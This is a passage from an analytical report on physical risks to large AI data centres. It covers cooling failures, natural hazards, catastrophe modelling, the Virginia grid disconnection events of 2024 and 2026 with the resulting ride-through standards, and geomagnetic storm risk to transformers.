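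The Dutch incident provides a rough check on the table. The hall reached 44°C two hours and five minutes after the pumps stopped. If it started at 24°C, it warmed by about 0.16°C per minute, far more slowly than in any row, because the room's air, walls and equipment absorbed heat too. With twelve times the power and the same surroundings, the hall would have reached 44°C in about ten minutes. Google's staff took three and a half hours to shut down all the machines they could reach, so a dense AI hall would need automatic protection.

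Liquid cooling can make a site less sensitive to heatwaves. In January 2026 Nvidia announced that its Vera Rubin racks could use cooling water at 45°C. A dry cooler can bring water down to that temperature when the outside air is at 40°C, so the site may not need chillers. Heat like London's in 2022 would pose little risk to such a site, but a pump failure would require a response within seconds.

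### Why the chips usually survive

AI chips measure their own temperature. If they get too hot, they slow down to use less power, and at a higher limit they switch off. Controllers in the rack can also cut the power if they detect a leak or too little coolant flow. Unlike a nuclear reactor, which continues to produce heat after shutdown, a chip stops producing heat almost as soon as the current stops. If the protection works, a loss of cooling only interrupts computing.

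Reports from 2022 and 2026 describe shutdowns caused by heat. Google and Oracle shut down servers in London to avoid damage. In the Netherlands, six storage clusters shut down automatically and returned to service the same night. Staff had to shut down other equipment there, and Google is working to automate more of that process.

Protection doesn't prevent all damage. Heat shortens the life of disks and batteries, and a sudden stop can corrupt data. Freezing is worse in one respect, because water expands as it turns to ice and can burst pipes and heat exchangers even when the chips are off. The operator then has to replace the broken parts as well as wait for warmer weather.

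### Deliberate interference with cooling

No publicly documented attack has stopped a data centre by targeting only its cooling. The drone strikes in the Gulf damaged cooling systems along with the buildings around them. In the closest known case, malicious software disrupted the controllers of a district heating system in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024, leaving more than 600 apartment buildings without heat for about two days in freezing weather.

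The equipment that controls cooling and UPS units has had similar weaknesses. The security companies Armis, in 2022, and Trellix, in 2023, reported serious flaws in widely used UPS and power management products. Some of these flaws could have let an intruder interrupt the power supply. The makers released fixes, but operators can be slow to install them because updating a cooling or power controller can itself cause an outage.

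These flaws show that an attack is possible, but they are weak evidence of how likely one is. The accidents are a better guide to how severe one would be. In the Netherlands, an offline controller stopped the chilled water, which is roughly what an intruder might achieve. The outage lasted less than a day, and no loss of servers was reported. Protection inside the chips and racks should work independently of the building's controls. Where it does, interfering with the cooling would probably interrupt an AI site rather than destroy its chips. Recovery would take longer if the chillers were damaged.

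### Floods, storms, fire and earthquakes

Other natural hazards can destroy equipment, and their recovery times vary much more than those of cooling failures.

| Hazard | Example | Effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | Datagram, New York, during Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Seawater filled the basement and disabled the pumps that supplied fuel to the generators | Several days |
| Hurricane | US climate data centre in Asheville, North Carolina, after Hurricane Helene, 2024 | The site lost utilities and network links; the archive survived | Weeks |
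| Tornado | St. John's hospital, Joplin, Missouri, 2011 | The tornado wrecked the building three weeks after the hospital had moved patient records to a distant data centre | Records survived; a temporary hospital opened in a week and a permanent one in 2015 |
| Extreme cold | Samsung chip plant, Austin, Texas, 2021 | A power cut during a winter storm stopped production | About six weeks |
| Wildfire | Keysight headquarters and chip plant, Santa Rosa, California, 2017 | Fire destroyed small buildings and smoke entered the main ones | Weeks |
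| Earthquake | Renesas chip plant, Naka, Japan, 2011 | Shaking damaged the building and its tools | Nearly 3 months to restart, more than 6 to reach full output |

Chip plants are an imperfect guide to data centres. They contain half-finished wafers that an interruption can ruin and tools that technicians must realign after shaking, so a data centre with a sound building might restart sooner. But damage to a chip plant can delay recovery at data centres elsewhere. If an earthquake stopped advanced chip production in Taiwan, a campus that lost its chips in an unrelated fire would have to wait longer for replacements.

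A hazard's strength at the site matters more than at its centre. After the magnitude-7 earthquake of April 2024, the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC had more than 70% of its tools running again within ten hours. The epicentre was across the island from its main plants. Most large AI sites face only some of these hazards. A campus in Ohio has little reason to prepare for a tropical storm surge, and a tornado could reach it but would probably miss.

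### How a catastrophe model works

Insurers estimate such risks with catastrophe models, which have three main parts. The hazard part is a large set of possible events, such as thousands of simulated storms, each with a yearly probability and an intensity at every location. The exposure part lists what stands at each location and its value. The fragility part gives the probability of damage at each intensity. The model combines the three to estimate the loss from each event, then uses those losses to calculate the expected annual loss.

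Suppose the reference campus is near a river, and a deep enough flood would ruin the switchgear that supplies half of it. Replacing the switchgear would take 44 weeks at the average lead time, so the campus would lose 0.5 gigawatts × 308 days = 154 gigawatt-days. The flood probabilities and chances of damage below are invented.

| Water depth at the site | Yearly probability | Chance of ruining the switchgear | Expected annual loss (gigawatt-days) |
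|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 1% | 5% | 0.08 |
| 1 m | 0.2% | 50% | 0.15 |
| 2 m | 0.05% | 95% | 0.07 |

The total expected loss is about 0.30 gigawatt-days a year. The most common flood does little harm and the deepest is very rare, so the one in between contributes most. If the owner raises the switchgear by a metre, only the 2-metre flood still reaches it, with an effective depth of 1 metre. The expected loss then falls by 87%, to 0.0005 × 0.5 × 154 = 0.04 gigawatt-days a year.

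A model that covers several sites applies each simulated event to all of them at once, so it also accounts for common-cause failures. Its fragility estimates are probably its weakest part, because insurers have long records of damage to houses and offices but few claims from liquid-cooled halls. A small error in the water depth at which equipment fails can change the result severalfold.

### Studies of climate risk to data centres

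XDI, an Australian company that analyses climate risk, used a model of this type in its *2025 Global Data Centre Physical Climate Risk and Adaptation Report*. The report covered nearly 9,000 existing and planned data centres and eight hazards, including floods, tropical cyclone winds and forest fires. XDI counts a site as high-risk if its expected annual damage is at least 1% of the cost of rebuilding it. More than one in ten data centres in the Asia-Pacific region were high-risk in 2025, and XDI expects more than one in eight to be by 2050. It expects the share to be 20% or more in 2050 in some large hubs elsewhere, including New Jersey and Hamburg.

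XDI sells this kind of analysis, so it benefits if owners worry about the results. The threshold also measures physical damage rather than lost service. For the reference campus, with $12 billion of land, buildings and utility works, 1% would be up to $120 million a year. The London heatwave would barely count towards this threshold, because it stopped servers for most of a day but apparently destroyed few of them.

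In June 2026, *The summer heat is hitting data centers hard* (Hale, 2026) reported that more than half of the world's data centre capacity is at risk from rising temperatures, heatwaves, drought and water stress. Drought matters mainly to sites that cool by evaporating water, and a site with dry coolers in the same region may be almost unaffected. The figure also doesn't include the yearly probability of an outage or its length. The capacity at risk could face a one-day interruption every 20 years, an expected loss of 0.05 gigawatt-days a year for each gigawatt at risk, or much longer or more frequent outages.

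## The Virginia grid fault of 2024: many data centres disconnecting at once

A fault on a single power line can make many data centres disconnect from the grid at once without damaging any of them. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges into the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. Over the next 82 seconds, about 1,500 megawatts of data centre load disconnected from the grid, slightly more than the reference campus would draw with cooling included.

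The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's power grid, reported in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* that the data centres' own protection systems disconnected this load by switching the sites to backup power. Utility equipment disconnected none of it.

### Six voltage dips in 82 seconds

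A short circuit on a power line lowers the voltage in the surrounding network until circuit breakers at both ends of the line open, usually within a tenth of a second. Many faults on overhead lines are brief, so the breakers automatically close again to restore the line. If the fault is still there, the voltage dips again and the breakers reopen.

The failed arrester created a permanent fault, so every reclosing caused another voltage dip. The two ends of the line first reclosed together, then each made two more attempts at different times, for a total of six dips including the original.

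| Dip | Seconds after the first | Length (milliseconds) | Dips in the past minute, including this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 42 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 66 | 2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 58 | 3 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 50 | 4 |
| 5 | 76.2 | 66 | 2 |
| 6 | 81.7 | 59 | 2 |

Voltage in the affected area fell to between 25% and 40% of normal. The breakers worked correctly every time. About 1,260 of the 1,500 megawatts of data-centre load disconnected at the third dip and did not reconnect for hours.

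### Why separate sites reacted alike

The voltage dips reached all the sites near the line at almost the same moment, and their UPS units took over the load. After a single dip, a UPS with batteries normally returns the load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. Some sites have a rotary UPS, which combines a flywheel with a diesel engine, and staff usually have to switch it back to the grid by hand.

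Many sites also count voltage dips. Typically, if three occur within a minute, the site switches to backup power and stays there until someone reconnects it. NERC's *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (2025) calls this a "3 strikes you're out" philosophy. In July 2024 the third dip came after 16 seconds, so counters at separate sites reached their limit at the same time.

The setting makes sense for one building, because repeated dips suggest that the grid supply is unreliable and each one draws on the batteries. Shalin Savalia, who designs data centre power systems at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that companies copied reference designs from campus to campus. The sites therefore had similar protection as well as a shared grid, which made a common-cause failure likely.

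Small differences in the settings would have changed the outcome. No minute contained more than four dips, so a counter with a limit of five would not have disconnected its site. A limit of four would have delayed the disconnection by only five seconds. The utility could also have stopped after the first reclosing, which would have left the count at two. However, some lines that would recover on a later attempt would then stay out of service. NERC advises utilities to consider the likely loss of load when they set up reclosing.

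### The surplus on the grid

When a large load disappears, power stations briefly produce more than customers use. The surplus speeds up their rotating machines, which raises the grid's frequency. If the frequency is *f*, the surplus is *P* and the machines store energy *E*, the frequency initially rises at a rate of

*f* × *P* / (2*E*)

Suppose a 60-hertz grid stores 1,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy in its rotating machines. A surplus of 1.5 gigawatts raises the frequency by 60 × 1.5 / (2 × 1,000) = 0.045 hertz per second until generators reduce their output. In a smaller grid with 200 gigawatt-seconds, the frequency rises five times as fast. Both energy figures are illustrative.

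Voltage rises too, because lightly loaded lines need less voltage support than heavily loaded ones. Capacitors that held the voltage up before the load dropped now push it too high, so operators have to disconnect them.

The Virginia fault did not bring the grid close to failure. Frequency peaked at 60.047 hertz and returned to 60 in about four minutes. Voltage reached 107% of normal, and operators switched off capacitors to lower it. NERC was concerned because grid operators had long planned for the sudden loss of large power stations, but not for the simultaneous loss of so much load. If many sites reconnect at once, they can cause the opposite problem, a sudden shortage of power.

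The data centres face a different risk, because they all depend on their backup supplies at the same time. If 60 sites switch to generators and each has a 1% chance that its generators fail to start (both numbers are invented), there is a 45% chance that at least one site loses power.

### Larger losses in 2025 and 2026

According to PJM, the grid operator for Virginia and much of the surrounding region, another fault in local utility Dominion Energy's area led to a loss of about 1,500 megawatts on 17 February 2025. Savalia cites a NERC count of two data centre losses above 1 gigawatt in 2025, and many more above 0.1 gigawatts.

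Cryptocurrency mines behave similarly. *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* describes a NERC review of 26 events in Texas between January 2023 and September 2025, which found that the mines' power consumption could fall by 17% to 95% within milliseconds of a fault.

The largest such event in PJM's history came on 22 July 2026. At 07:56 a conductor pulled free from its connector on a 230-kilovolt line in northern Virginia, apparently because badly tightened bolts had let the connection overheat. About 3,800 megawatts of load moved to backup power, according to *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026). That was two and a half times the load that disconnected in 2024, and grid frequency rose about twice as far above normal, peaking at 60.092 hertz. PJM brought the imbalance back within its limits in nine minutes, and the data centres returned to the grid within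 half an hour.

Dominion's preliminary timeline shows two waves of disconnections, 2,970 megawatts at 07:56:33 and 1,099 megawatts at 07:57:40. PJM says the first wave raised the voltage so much that it triggered the second. If so, disconnections can spread through the grid, because sites can be tripped by the voltage rise from other sites disconnecting as well as by the original fault.

The timing leaves some doubt. PJM's measurements show that total load had already fallen by 3,779 megawatts at 07:56:45, almost a minute before Dominion's second wave. Dominion also records a reclosing attempt ten seconds before that wave, so another dip may have contributed.

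### What this means for other threats

In July 2026 one failed connector caused the loss of about 22% of the load in Dominion's area without damaging any data centres. Any sharp voltage disturbance from a storm, sabotage or a wartime strike can have a similar effect, and a solar storm can also disturb the voltage. An attack may therefore disconnect far more data centres from the grid than it damages.

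Counting affected sites can also make an event look more severe than it was. An undamaged site usually returns within hours, while the damaged Amazon sites in the Gulf were out for months. If the reference campus disconnected from the grid for four hours, it would lose nothing as long as its backup worked and covered its full load. With enough generators for only 60% of its load, it would lose 0.4 × 4/24 = 0.07 gigawatt-days.

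Joint disconnections are frequent, however. The Dominion area had three losses of more than a gigawatt between July 2024 and early December 2026, a little more than one a year. If the campus were there and disconnected every time, its expected annual loss would be about 0.08 gigawatt-days, twice the figure for the London heatwave. This estimate is probably too high, because the counting period begins with an event, which inflates the rate, and because not every site disconnects each time.

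The consequences would be worse if the original cause also cut grid power for days. Every site in the region would then need diesel at once, and operators would compete for the same tankers.

### The case for disconnecting

Data centre operators set their protection systems to keep the computers running. According to Savalia, they reason that switching to batteries costs nothing, while a rack losing power can cost a great deal. The same logic applies to cooling, since a very brief voltage drop stopped the pumps at Google's Dutch data centre.

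Ride-through (staying connected during a dip) can also be expensive to add. Some sites need only new settings, but others have UPS software that wasn't designed to be adjusted this way, or need design changes that take years. Savalia argues that the industry should adopt ride-through wherever possible, but concedes that some installed equipment can't do it at all.

The largest AI sites may have less reason to disconnect than ordinary data centres, because some lack the generators to carry their full load and would have to interrupt training.

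### The case for ride-through

Grid operators object that the sites disconnect after routine faults that the breakers have already cleared. "They should not disconnect from the grid," Emanuel Bernabeu, chair of PJM's operating committee, said after the July 2026 event. Each site disconnects to protect itself, but the resulting surplus power affects every customer. If the surplus grew large enough to disconnect power stations, the data centres could face the long blackout that their backups are meant to cover.

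PJM compares the problem to one it had with wind and solar farms, whose electronics used to disconnect during minor disturbances. PJM approved voluntary ride-through guidelines for those farms in 2019. Savalia notes that mandatory standards followed, and expects the same for data centres.

None of the joint disconnections described here caused a blackout, and PJM reported no significant effect on reliability even in July 2026. The argument for ride-through therefore rests mainly on expected growth in data-centre demand. PJM forecast in 2025 that data centres would add 30 gigawatts to peak demand between 2024 and 2030, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

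The two sides are fairly close, because ride-through does not require the servers to run on bad power. *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026), a proposal presented for PJM, would let a site reduce its grid consumption as needed during a deep voltage dip, but the site would have to return to more than 90% of its earlier level within two seconds of the voltage recovering. Batteries can power the servers in the meantime. The conflict is mostly over equipment that keeps a site off the grid until someone reconnects it.

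### What NERC and regulators now require

NERC first issued recommendations in an alert in September 2025, and the replies showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for large computing loads. NERC (2026) acknowledged that existing planning studies had not predicted the losses. On 4 May 2026 it issued its third-ever Level 3 alert, the highest level, according to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*.

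NERC's *Essential Action to Industry* (2026), the text of that alert, lists seven actions for grid companies, including collecting data centres' UPS settings, installing fault recorders and testing new sites with the voltage 10% above and below normal. The companies had to report their progress by 3 August but face no penalty for not taking the actions. NERC also asks them to prevent routine faults from interrupting supply to computing loads, but this excludes reductions that customers start themselves, as in 2024. For those, NERC asks grid companies to work with data centres on ride-through "where possible".

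On 16 July 2026, six days before the largest event, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to submit mandatory standards by the end of the year (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). Walton's *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (2026) reports that the proposed standards passed their final industry ballot in October and would apply to computing loads of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. An earlier draft had set the threshold at 20 megawatts. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

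This first set of standards covers connection requirements and data for planning models. PJM does not expect NERC's minimum ride-through requirements until 2027. Regional grid operators and utilities have acted sooner, as Egan and Choi's comparison shows.

| Organisation | Main ride-through requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dominion, Virginia | Stay connected through at least six reclosing attempts of 50–70 milliseconds each | Established |
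| AEP, a utility in several states | Stay connected through at least two consecutive voltage disturbances | Established |
| ERCOT, the Texas grid operator | Return to more than 90% of earlier consumption within 2 seconds of voltage recovery | In effect since 1 August 2026 |
| MISO, a grid operator in the central United States | The same within 1 second, by default | Draft |
| PJM | The same within 2 seconds | Proposed in September 2026; ride-through rules filed with FERC in November |

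Dominion's requirement closely matches the six dips of July 2024. AEP's minimum would not have prevented that event, because it allows a counter to disconnect a site at the third dip.

Existing sites will be slower to change. The Texas rule exempts data centres that were operating, had approval to connect, or had signed a connection agreement by 14 November 2025. It also delays full enforcement for dips to between 50% and 80% of normal voltage until 2028. PJM's draft rules, published in September (PJM, 2026), put sites that had begun a connection study before 1 November 2026 in a separate transitional category. Even if FERC approves every proposal, many of the data centres most likely to disconnect together may keep their current settings for years.

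## Solar storms: Quebec 1989, May 2024 and the hundred-year storm

A geomagnetic storm is a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by matter and magnetic field thrown out by the Sun. It drives nearly direct currents through long power lines and transformers, and can disturb the voltage of several regional grids at the same time. In March 1989 a storm blacked out the Canadian province of Quebec in 92 seconds. In May 2024 the strongest storm in two decades did not interrupt supply from the North American transmission grid. The storm of 1859, which many experts consider the largest on record, happened before there were power grids, so its likely effect today can only be calculated, and the estimates are disputed.

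### From the Sun to a transformer

The storms that threaten power grids begin with a coronal mass ejection, an eruption of charged gas from the Sun's atmosphere that carries its own magnetic field. At 1,000 kilometres per second, it takes about 42 hours to reach Earth. If its field points south, opposite to Earth's, the two fields can connect and let energy into the space around Earth. Strong electric currents then flow about 100 kilometres above the ground, mostly near the magnetic poles, and the magnetic field below them fluctuates.

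A changing magnetic field produces an electric field in the ground. This electric field is stronger where the magnetic field changes faster and where the rock conducts poorly. Power lines give the resulting current an easier path than the rock does. This geomagnetically induced current (GIC) enters the grid through a transformer's earth connection, flows along a line and returns to the ground through another transformer.

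GIC varies so slowly compared with the grid's 60 cycles a second that it acts like direct current in a transformer. The transformer's iron core normally magnetises in one direction and then the other during each cycle. GIC adds a steady magnetising force in one direction, so the core saturates for part of each cycle, meaning it cannot magnetise any further.

When a transformer's core saturates, magnetic field leaks into the surrounding windings and steel parts and heats them, which ages the insulation and can ruin the transformer. The transformer also draws more reactive power, which flows back and forth between magnetic and electric fields without doing work, and this extra draw lowers the grid's voltage. The saturated core also distorts the current by adding harmonics, which are components at multiples of the grid's frequency. Harmonics can cause protective relays to disconnect sound equipment.

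### How much current a line picks up

If the electric field *E* points along a line of length *L*, and the circuit has resistance *R*, the current is

*I* = *E* × *L* / *R*

A field of 2 volts per kilometre along a 150-kilometre line would produce 300 volts. Oughton, Bor and colleagues, in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, use a resistance of 0.0141 ohms per kilometre for each of the three conductors of a 500-kilovolt line, or 2.1 ohms for this line. The transformer windings at the two ends might add 0.3 ohms and the earth connections 0.6, for a total of 3.0 ohms. The current in each conductor would then be 300 / 3.0 = 100 amperes. NERC requires a study of transformer heating at 75 amperes or more.

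A 230-kilovolt line has thinner conductors with more resistance, so the same field would drive only about 36 amperes through it. Current would also rise with line length, from 27 amperes at 15 kilometres to 117 at 300 kilometres, but it would not exceed 142 at any length, because a longer line adds resistance as well as voltage.

Latitude and geology often matter more. NERC's benchmark for a once-in-a-century storm has a peak field of 8 volts per kilometre at 60° geomagnetic latitude, which engineers measure relative to the Earth's magnetic poles, over the poorly conducting rock of Quebec. For other places NERC uses

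*E* = 8 × α × β, with α = 0.001 × e^(0.115 × latitude)

The factor β is 1 for Quebec's rock and lower where the ground conducts better. The table shows the formula's results for the 150-kilometre line, using an illustrative β of 0.3 for well-conducting ground.

| Geomagnetic latitude | Ground factor β | Peak field (V/km) | Current per conductor (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° (northern Quebec) | 1 | 8.0 | 400 |
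| 50° (roughly Ohio and northern Virginia) | 1 | 2.5 | 126 |
| 50° | 0.3 | 0.75 | 38 |
| 40° (roughly central Texas) | 1 | 0.8 | 40 |
| 40° | 0.3 | 0.24 | 12 |

Moving ten degrees towards the equator cuts the field by about two thirds, and geology can make a similar difference within one state. *A State-Level Assessment of Space Weather Impact on the Virginia Power Grid* (Verma, Bor and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that the sites with the highest and lowest estimated 100-year fields of any surveyed in the north-eastern United States are both in Virginia.

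A real grid is a mesh of lines pointing in many directions, so the currents partly cancel at some substations and add up at others. NERC's benchmark averages the field over a wide area, and local peaks can be much higher than that average.

### Quebec, March 1989

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reconstructs the blackout in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2018). The storm came in several bursts an hour or two apart. Operators at Hydro-Québec, the provincial utility, coped with the first burst to affect their grid, but not with the next.

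In Quebec in 1989, geomagnetically induced currents (GIC) saturated transformers, which then produced harmonics that caused voltage-support equipment at three substations to disconnect. The grid lost the reactive power this equipment supplied just as the saturated transformers needed more of it. Voltage became unstable and frequency fell for eight seconds. Relays then disconnected five lines that carried hydroelectric power from the north to the cities in the south, and the rest of the system collapsed.

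About 6 million people lost power. Half had it back in about seven hours and most within nine. Three transformers were damaged, none by overheating. Two were ruined by a voltage surge when the northern power stations were suddenly cut off from their customers, and a third failed at a substation that supplied reactive power. Oughton and colleagues cite a total repair cost of $13.2 million.

Overheating damaged transformers elsewhere, including two that failed in the United Kingdom. At the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, the operator found heat damage in all three units of a transformer bank a week after the storm, and in a fourth unit after another storm that September. No customers lost power as a result. GAO found no other significant effect of a geomagnetic storm on the US grid. Worldwide, it found only four storms since 1932 that had caused large outages or transformer damage.

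### May 2024

One group of sunspots sent at least five eruptions towards Earth on 8 and 9 May 2024, which travelled at about 1,000 kilometres per second and arrived on the afternoon of 10 May, according to *Superstorm and GIC in May 2024* (Chen, 2026). The resulting storm, now often called the Gannon storm, reached the top level of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's (NOAA) five-level scale.

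The North American grid remained stable and served all connected load throughout the three days of the May 2024 storm, according to Olson's NERC presentation *Gannon Storm* (2025). NERC's *May 2024 Geomagnetic Disturbance Event Review Plan* (2024) reports that operators saw isolated effects on transformers, voltage-support equipment, circuit breakers and harmonic filters.

| | March 1989 | May 2024 |
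|---|---|---|
| Greatest drop in the magnetic field near the equator | 589 nanoteslas | About 410 nanoteslas |
| Record of GIC | Few utilities measured it | Measurements from 47 US sites |
| Loss of supply | Quebec, about 9 hours for most customers | None from the North American transmission grid |
| Transformers | Damage in Canada, Britain and the United States | Isolated effects in North America |

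The first row shows the Dst index, the usual measure of a storm's overall size. The 2024 storm was about 30% weaker by this measure, which probably explains part of the difference. But Dst is a poor guide to the effect on a particular grid, because GIC depends on how fast the magnetic field changes overhead. Wilkerson (2025) found in *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* that the peak current at each site could be estimated from NERC's factors for latitude and ground. The measurements from 1989 are too sparse for a similar comparison between the two storms.

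Grid operators also became better prepared. After 1989 Hydro-Québec changed its protection settings so that harmonics were less likely to disconnect voltage-support equipment, and it added series capacitors, which block GIC, to its long lines. According to NERC (2024), NOAA telephoned grid coordinators six hours before the 2024 storm began, and the coordinators set up the system to withstand it. New Zealand's grid operator disconnected selected lines, and later measurements and modelling indicated that this had reduced GIC.

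Nobody knows how much of the better outcome came from preparation and how much came from the storm being weaker or from luck in where its strongest bursts fell. The 2024 storm shows that the North American grid can withstand a storm of that size, but not that it would withstand another like the 1989 storm, let alone the 1859 one.

### How often a storm like that of 1859 occurs

The 1859 storm is known as the Carrington event, after the British astronomer Richard Carrington, who saw the flare that preceded it. Telegraph operators reported sparks, fires and electric shocks. No global network of magnetic observatories existed yet, so estimates of the storm's Dst vary from about −850 nanoteslas to twice that.

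The space physicist Pete Riley made the best-known estimate of how often such a storm occurs in *On the probability of occurrence of extreme space weather events* (2012), putting the chance of a storm of at least 850 nanoteslas at about 12% per decade. Jeffrey Love and colleagues reached a similar result with a different method in *On the lognormality of historical magnetic storm intensity statistics* (2015). *Extreme geomagnetic storms* (2017), by Riley and Love, gave two estimates, one of them much lower. David Moriña and colleagues estimated a still lower probability in *Probability estimation of a Carrington-like geomagnetic storm* (2019).

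| Estimate | Chance per decade | 95% interval | Return period of the main estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riley, 2012, power law | 12% | – | About 80 years |
| Love and colleagues, 2015, lognormal | 11% | 4–21% | About 90 years |
| Riley and Love, 2017, power law | 10.3% | 0.9–18.7% | About 90 years |
| Riley and Love, 2017, lognormal | 3.0% | 0.6–9.0% | About 330 years |
| Moriña and colleagues, 2019 | 0.46–1.88% | – | About 530 to 2,200 years |

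Some experts still describe the Carrington event as a once-in-a-century storm. GAO notes that a storm in 1921 may have been about as large, and two such storms since 1859 would fit that description. Love, a geophysicist at the US Geological Survey (USGS), called them "100-year-type events" in USGS (2025). Two storms in under 170 years are harder to reconcile with the lower estimates, but are too few to rule them out. Other eruptions have missed Earth, including a very fast one that crossed its orbit in July 2012, when the planet was elsewhere.

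### Why the intervals are so wide

Good measurements cover several decades, and researchers want to know about events that may come once in several centuries. Extreme-value statistics deals with this by fitting a curve to the largest events on record and extending it beyond them. With a power law, the yearly rate of storms larger than *x* is

*r* × (*x* / *u*)^(−*k*)

where *r* is the yearly rate of storms above a threshold *u*, and *k* determines how quickly larger storms become rarer.

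Suppose a 60-year record contains 30 storms above a threshold of 250 nanoteslas, so the rate *r* is 0.5 a year. A storm of 850 nanoteslas is 3.4 times the threshold. These numbers are illustrative but close enough to the real record to show the difficulty.

| *k* | Yearly rate above 850 nanoteslas | Return period | Chance per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3% | 79 years | 12% |
| 4 | 0.37% | 267 years | 3.7% |
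| 5 | 0.11% | 909 years | 1.1% |

This small change in *k* covers most of the range between the published estimates. With 30 storms, the statistical error in *k* is about *k*/√30. If the best fit for *k* is 4, the 95% interval runs from about 2.6 to 5.4, and the return period could be from about 50 to 1,500 years.

That calculation assumes that storms follow a power law. A lognormal curve can fit the same storms about equally well but make larger ones less likely, as in Riley and Love's second estimate. The most extreme storms may also behave differently from moderate ones. According to GAO, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory concluded that statistical models of past storms do not accurately describe the probability of extreme events. More data will narrow these intervals only slowly, since another decade of records might add five storms to the thirty in this example.

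### A model of the hundred-year storm

Oughton and colleagues combined storm statistics, a model of the US grid and an economic model in a 2026 study in *AGU Advances*. According to Eos, the American Geophysical Union's news magazine, they found that a 100-year storm would cut off power to 3.5 million people and 91,000 businesses and cost $1.22 billion a day. A 250-year storm would cut off power to up to 5 million people and cost $1.81 billion a day.

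The model uses storms between 1985 and 2024. At each site where geophysicists have measured the ground's conductivity, the researchers fitted a lognormal curve to the strongest electric field in each storm. In the version Oughton and colleagues submitted for peer review, the highest peaks are about 25 volts per kilometre in a 100-year storm and 32 in a 250-year storm. The model applies these fields to more than 16,000 power lines to calculate the GIC at each substation. It then assigns each transformer a probability of failure and assumes that everyone whose nearest substation fails loses power.

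The submitted version of the paper estimated that 4.1 million people would lose power in a 100-year storm and 5.7 million in a 250-year storm, somewhat more than in the published version.

The researchers checked the model against currents that the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, measured in May 2024. The correlation between calculated and measured currents ranged from 0.02 at the worst site to 0.70 at the best, ignoring its sign because some instruments may have been connected backwards. At some sites, the measured average would have predicted the current better than the model did. The model reproduced slow variations, which matter most for heating, better than short peaks. The check supports using the model for broad regional patterns, but not for judging the transformer that serves one campus.

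The predicted outages held up less well when tested. Verma and colleagues adapted the model to Virginia and estimated that a 100-year storm would put 339,000 people there at risk of losing power. They calculated nearly as many, 323,000, for the storm of May 2024, but the grid served all its load. Operators' precautions may explain some of the gap, but the model probably exaggerates how easily GIC disables a transformer.

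One likely reason is that Oughton and colleagues treat 75 amperes, NERC's threshold for a heating study, as the current at which a transformer in good condition has a 50% chance of malfunction, and use a lower figure for older units. Their model also assumes that every place experiences its own worst field at the same moment, which would not happen in a real storm.

Oughton and colleagues nevertheless call their results a lower bound, because the model leaves out voltage collapse, cascading failures and the time needed to restore power. A storm like the one in 1989 could therefore black out far more people than the model predicts while damaging far fewer transformers. The figure of 3.5 million is better read as an estimate, probably a high one, of one kind of harm than as a forecast of the total outage.

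### The dispute over mass transformer loss

The American engineer and consultant John Kappenman made the most alarming forecast. In *Geomagnetic Storms and Their Impacts on the U.S. Power Grid* (2010), written for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, he calculated that a very severe storm could put more than 300 large transformers at risk of damage and leave more than 130 million people without power. A 2008 workshop report by the US National Research Council, which drew on his earlier work, mentioned a cost of $1–2 trillion in the first year and a recovery time of four to ten years.

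Such forecasts remain influential. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, published an opinion article warning that a Carrington-level storm could melt or destroy hundreds of transformers and cause blackouts lasting months or years.

NERC disagreed in its 2012 report on geomagnetic disturbances, judging that the most likely worst case was voltage collapse with limited equipment damage. In 2011, JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, wrote that it was not convinced Kappenman's worst case was plausible.

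The disagreement is mainly about timing. GIC can overheat a transformer only while it is energised and saturated, and dangerous heating usually takes minutes. A grid can collapse faster, as Quebec's did. *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather* (Oughton, Thomson and Gaunt, 2017) describes the view that instability shuts down the grid before it suffers much damage, and operators can then reconnect it. Kappenman's forecast holds only if many transformers overheat before the grid collapses, or fail at lower temperatures than the industry expects.

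Past storms provide some evidence for both. Quebec's grid collapsed and recovered within hours, but overvoltage from the collapse damaged transformers. The transformers at Salem overheated on a grid that stayed up. More than two weeks after the October 2003 storm, engineers in South Africa and Namibia found heat damage in as many as 15 transformers, although no outage had been reported. GAO writes only that the storm is suspected of contributing to the damage. A grid that holds its voltage through a storm thus exposes its transformers to heating for longer, so better protection against blackouts could increase the risk of damage.

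The evidence now favours the industry's view for storms up to the size of those in 1989 and 2024. Even with its pessimistic assumptions, the *AGU Advances* model predicts that about 1% of Americans would lose power in a 100-year storm, compared with roughly 40% in Kappenman's scenario. The question remains open for larger storms, and no Carrington-scale storm has hit a modern grid. Love told USGS that an intense storm could be far more hazardous than the power industry is prepared for. USGS's new map of a Carrington-scale storm shows the strongest effects in the East and Midwest.

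### What the reference campus would lose

A solar storm would endanger a data centre through its grid connection and the large transformers attached to it, rather than by harming the chips directly. Even at NERC's full 8 volts per kilometre, the voltage across a campus one kilometre wide would be 8 volts, far too little to drive a damaging current through its electronics.

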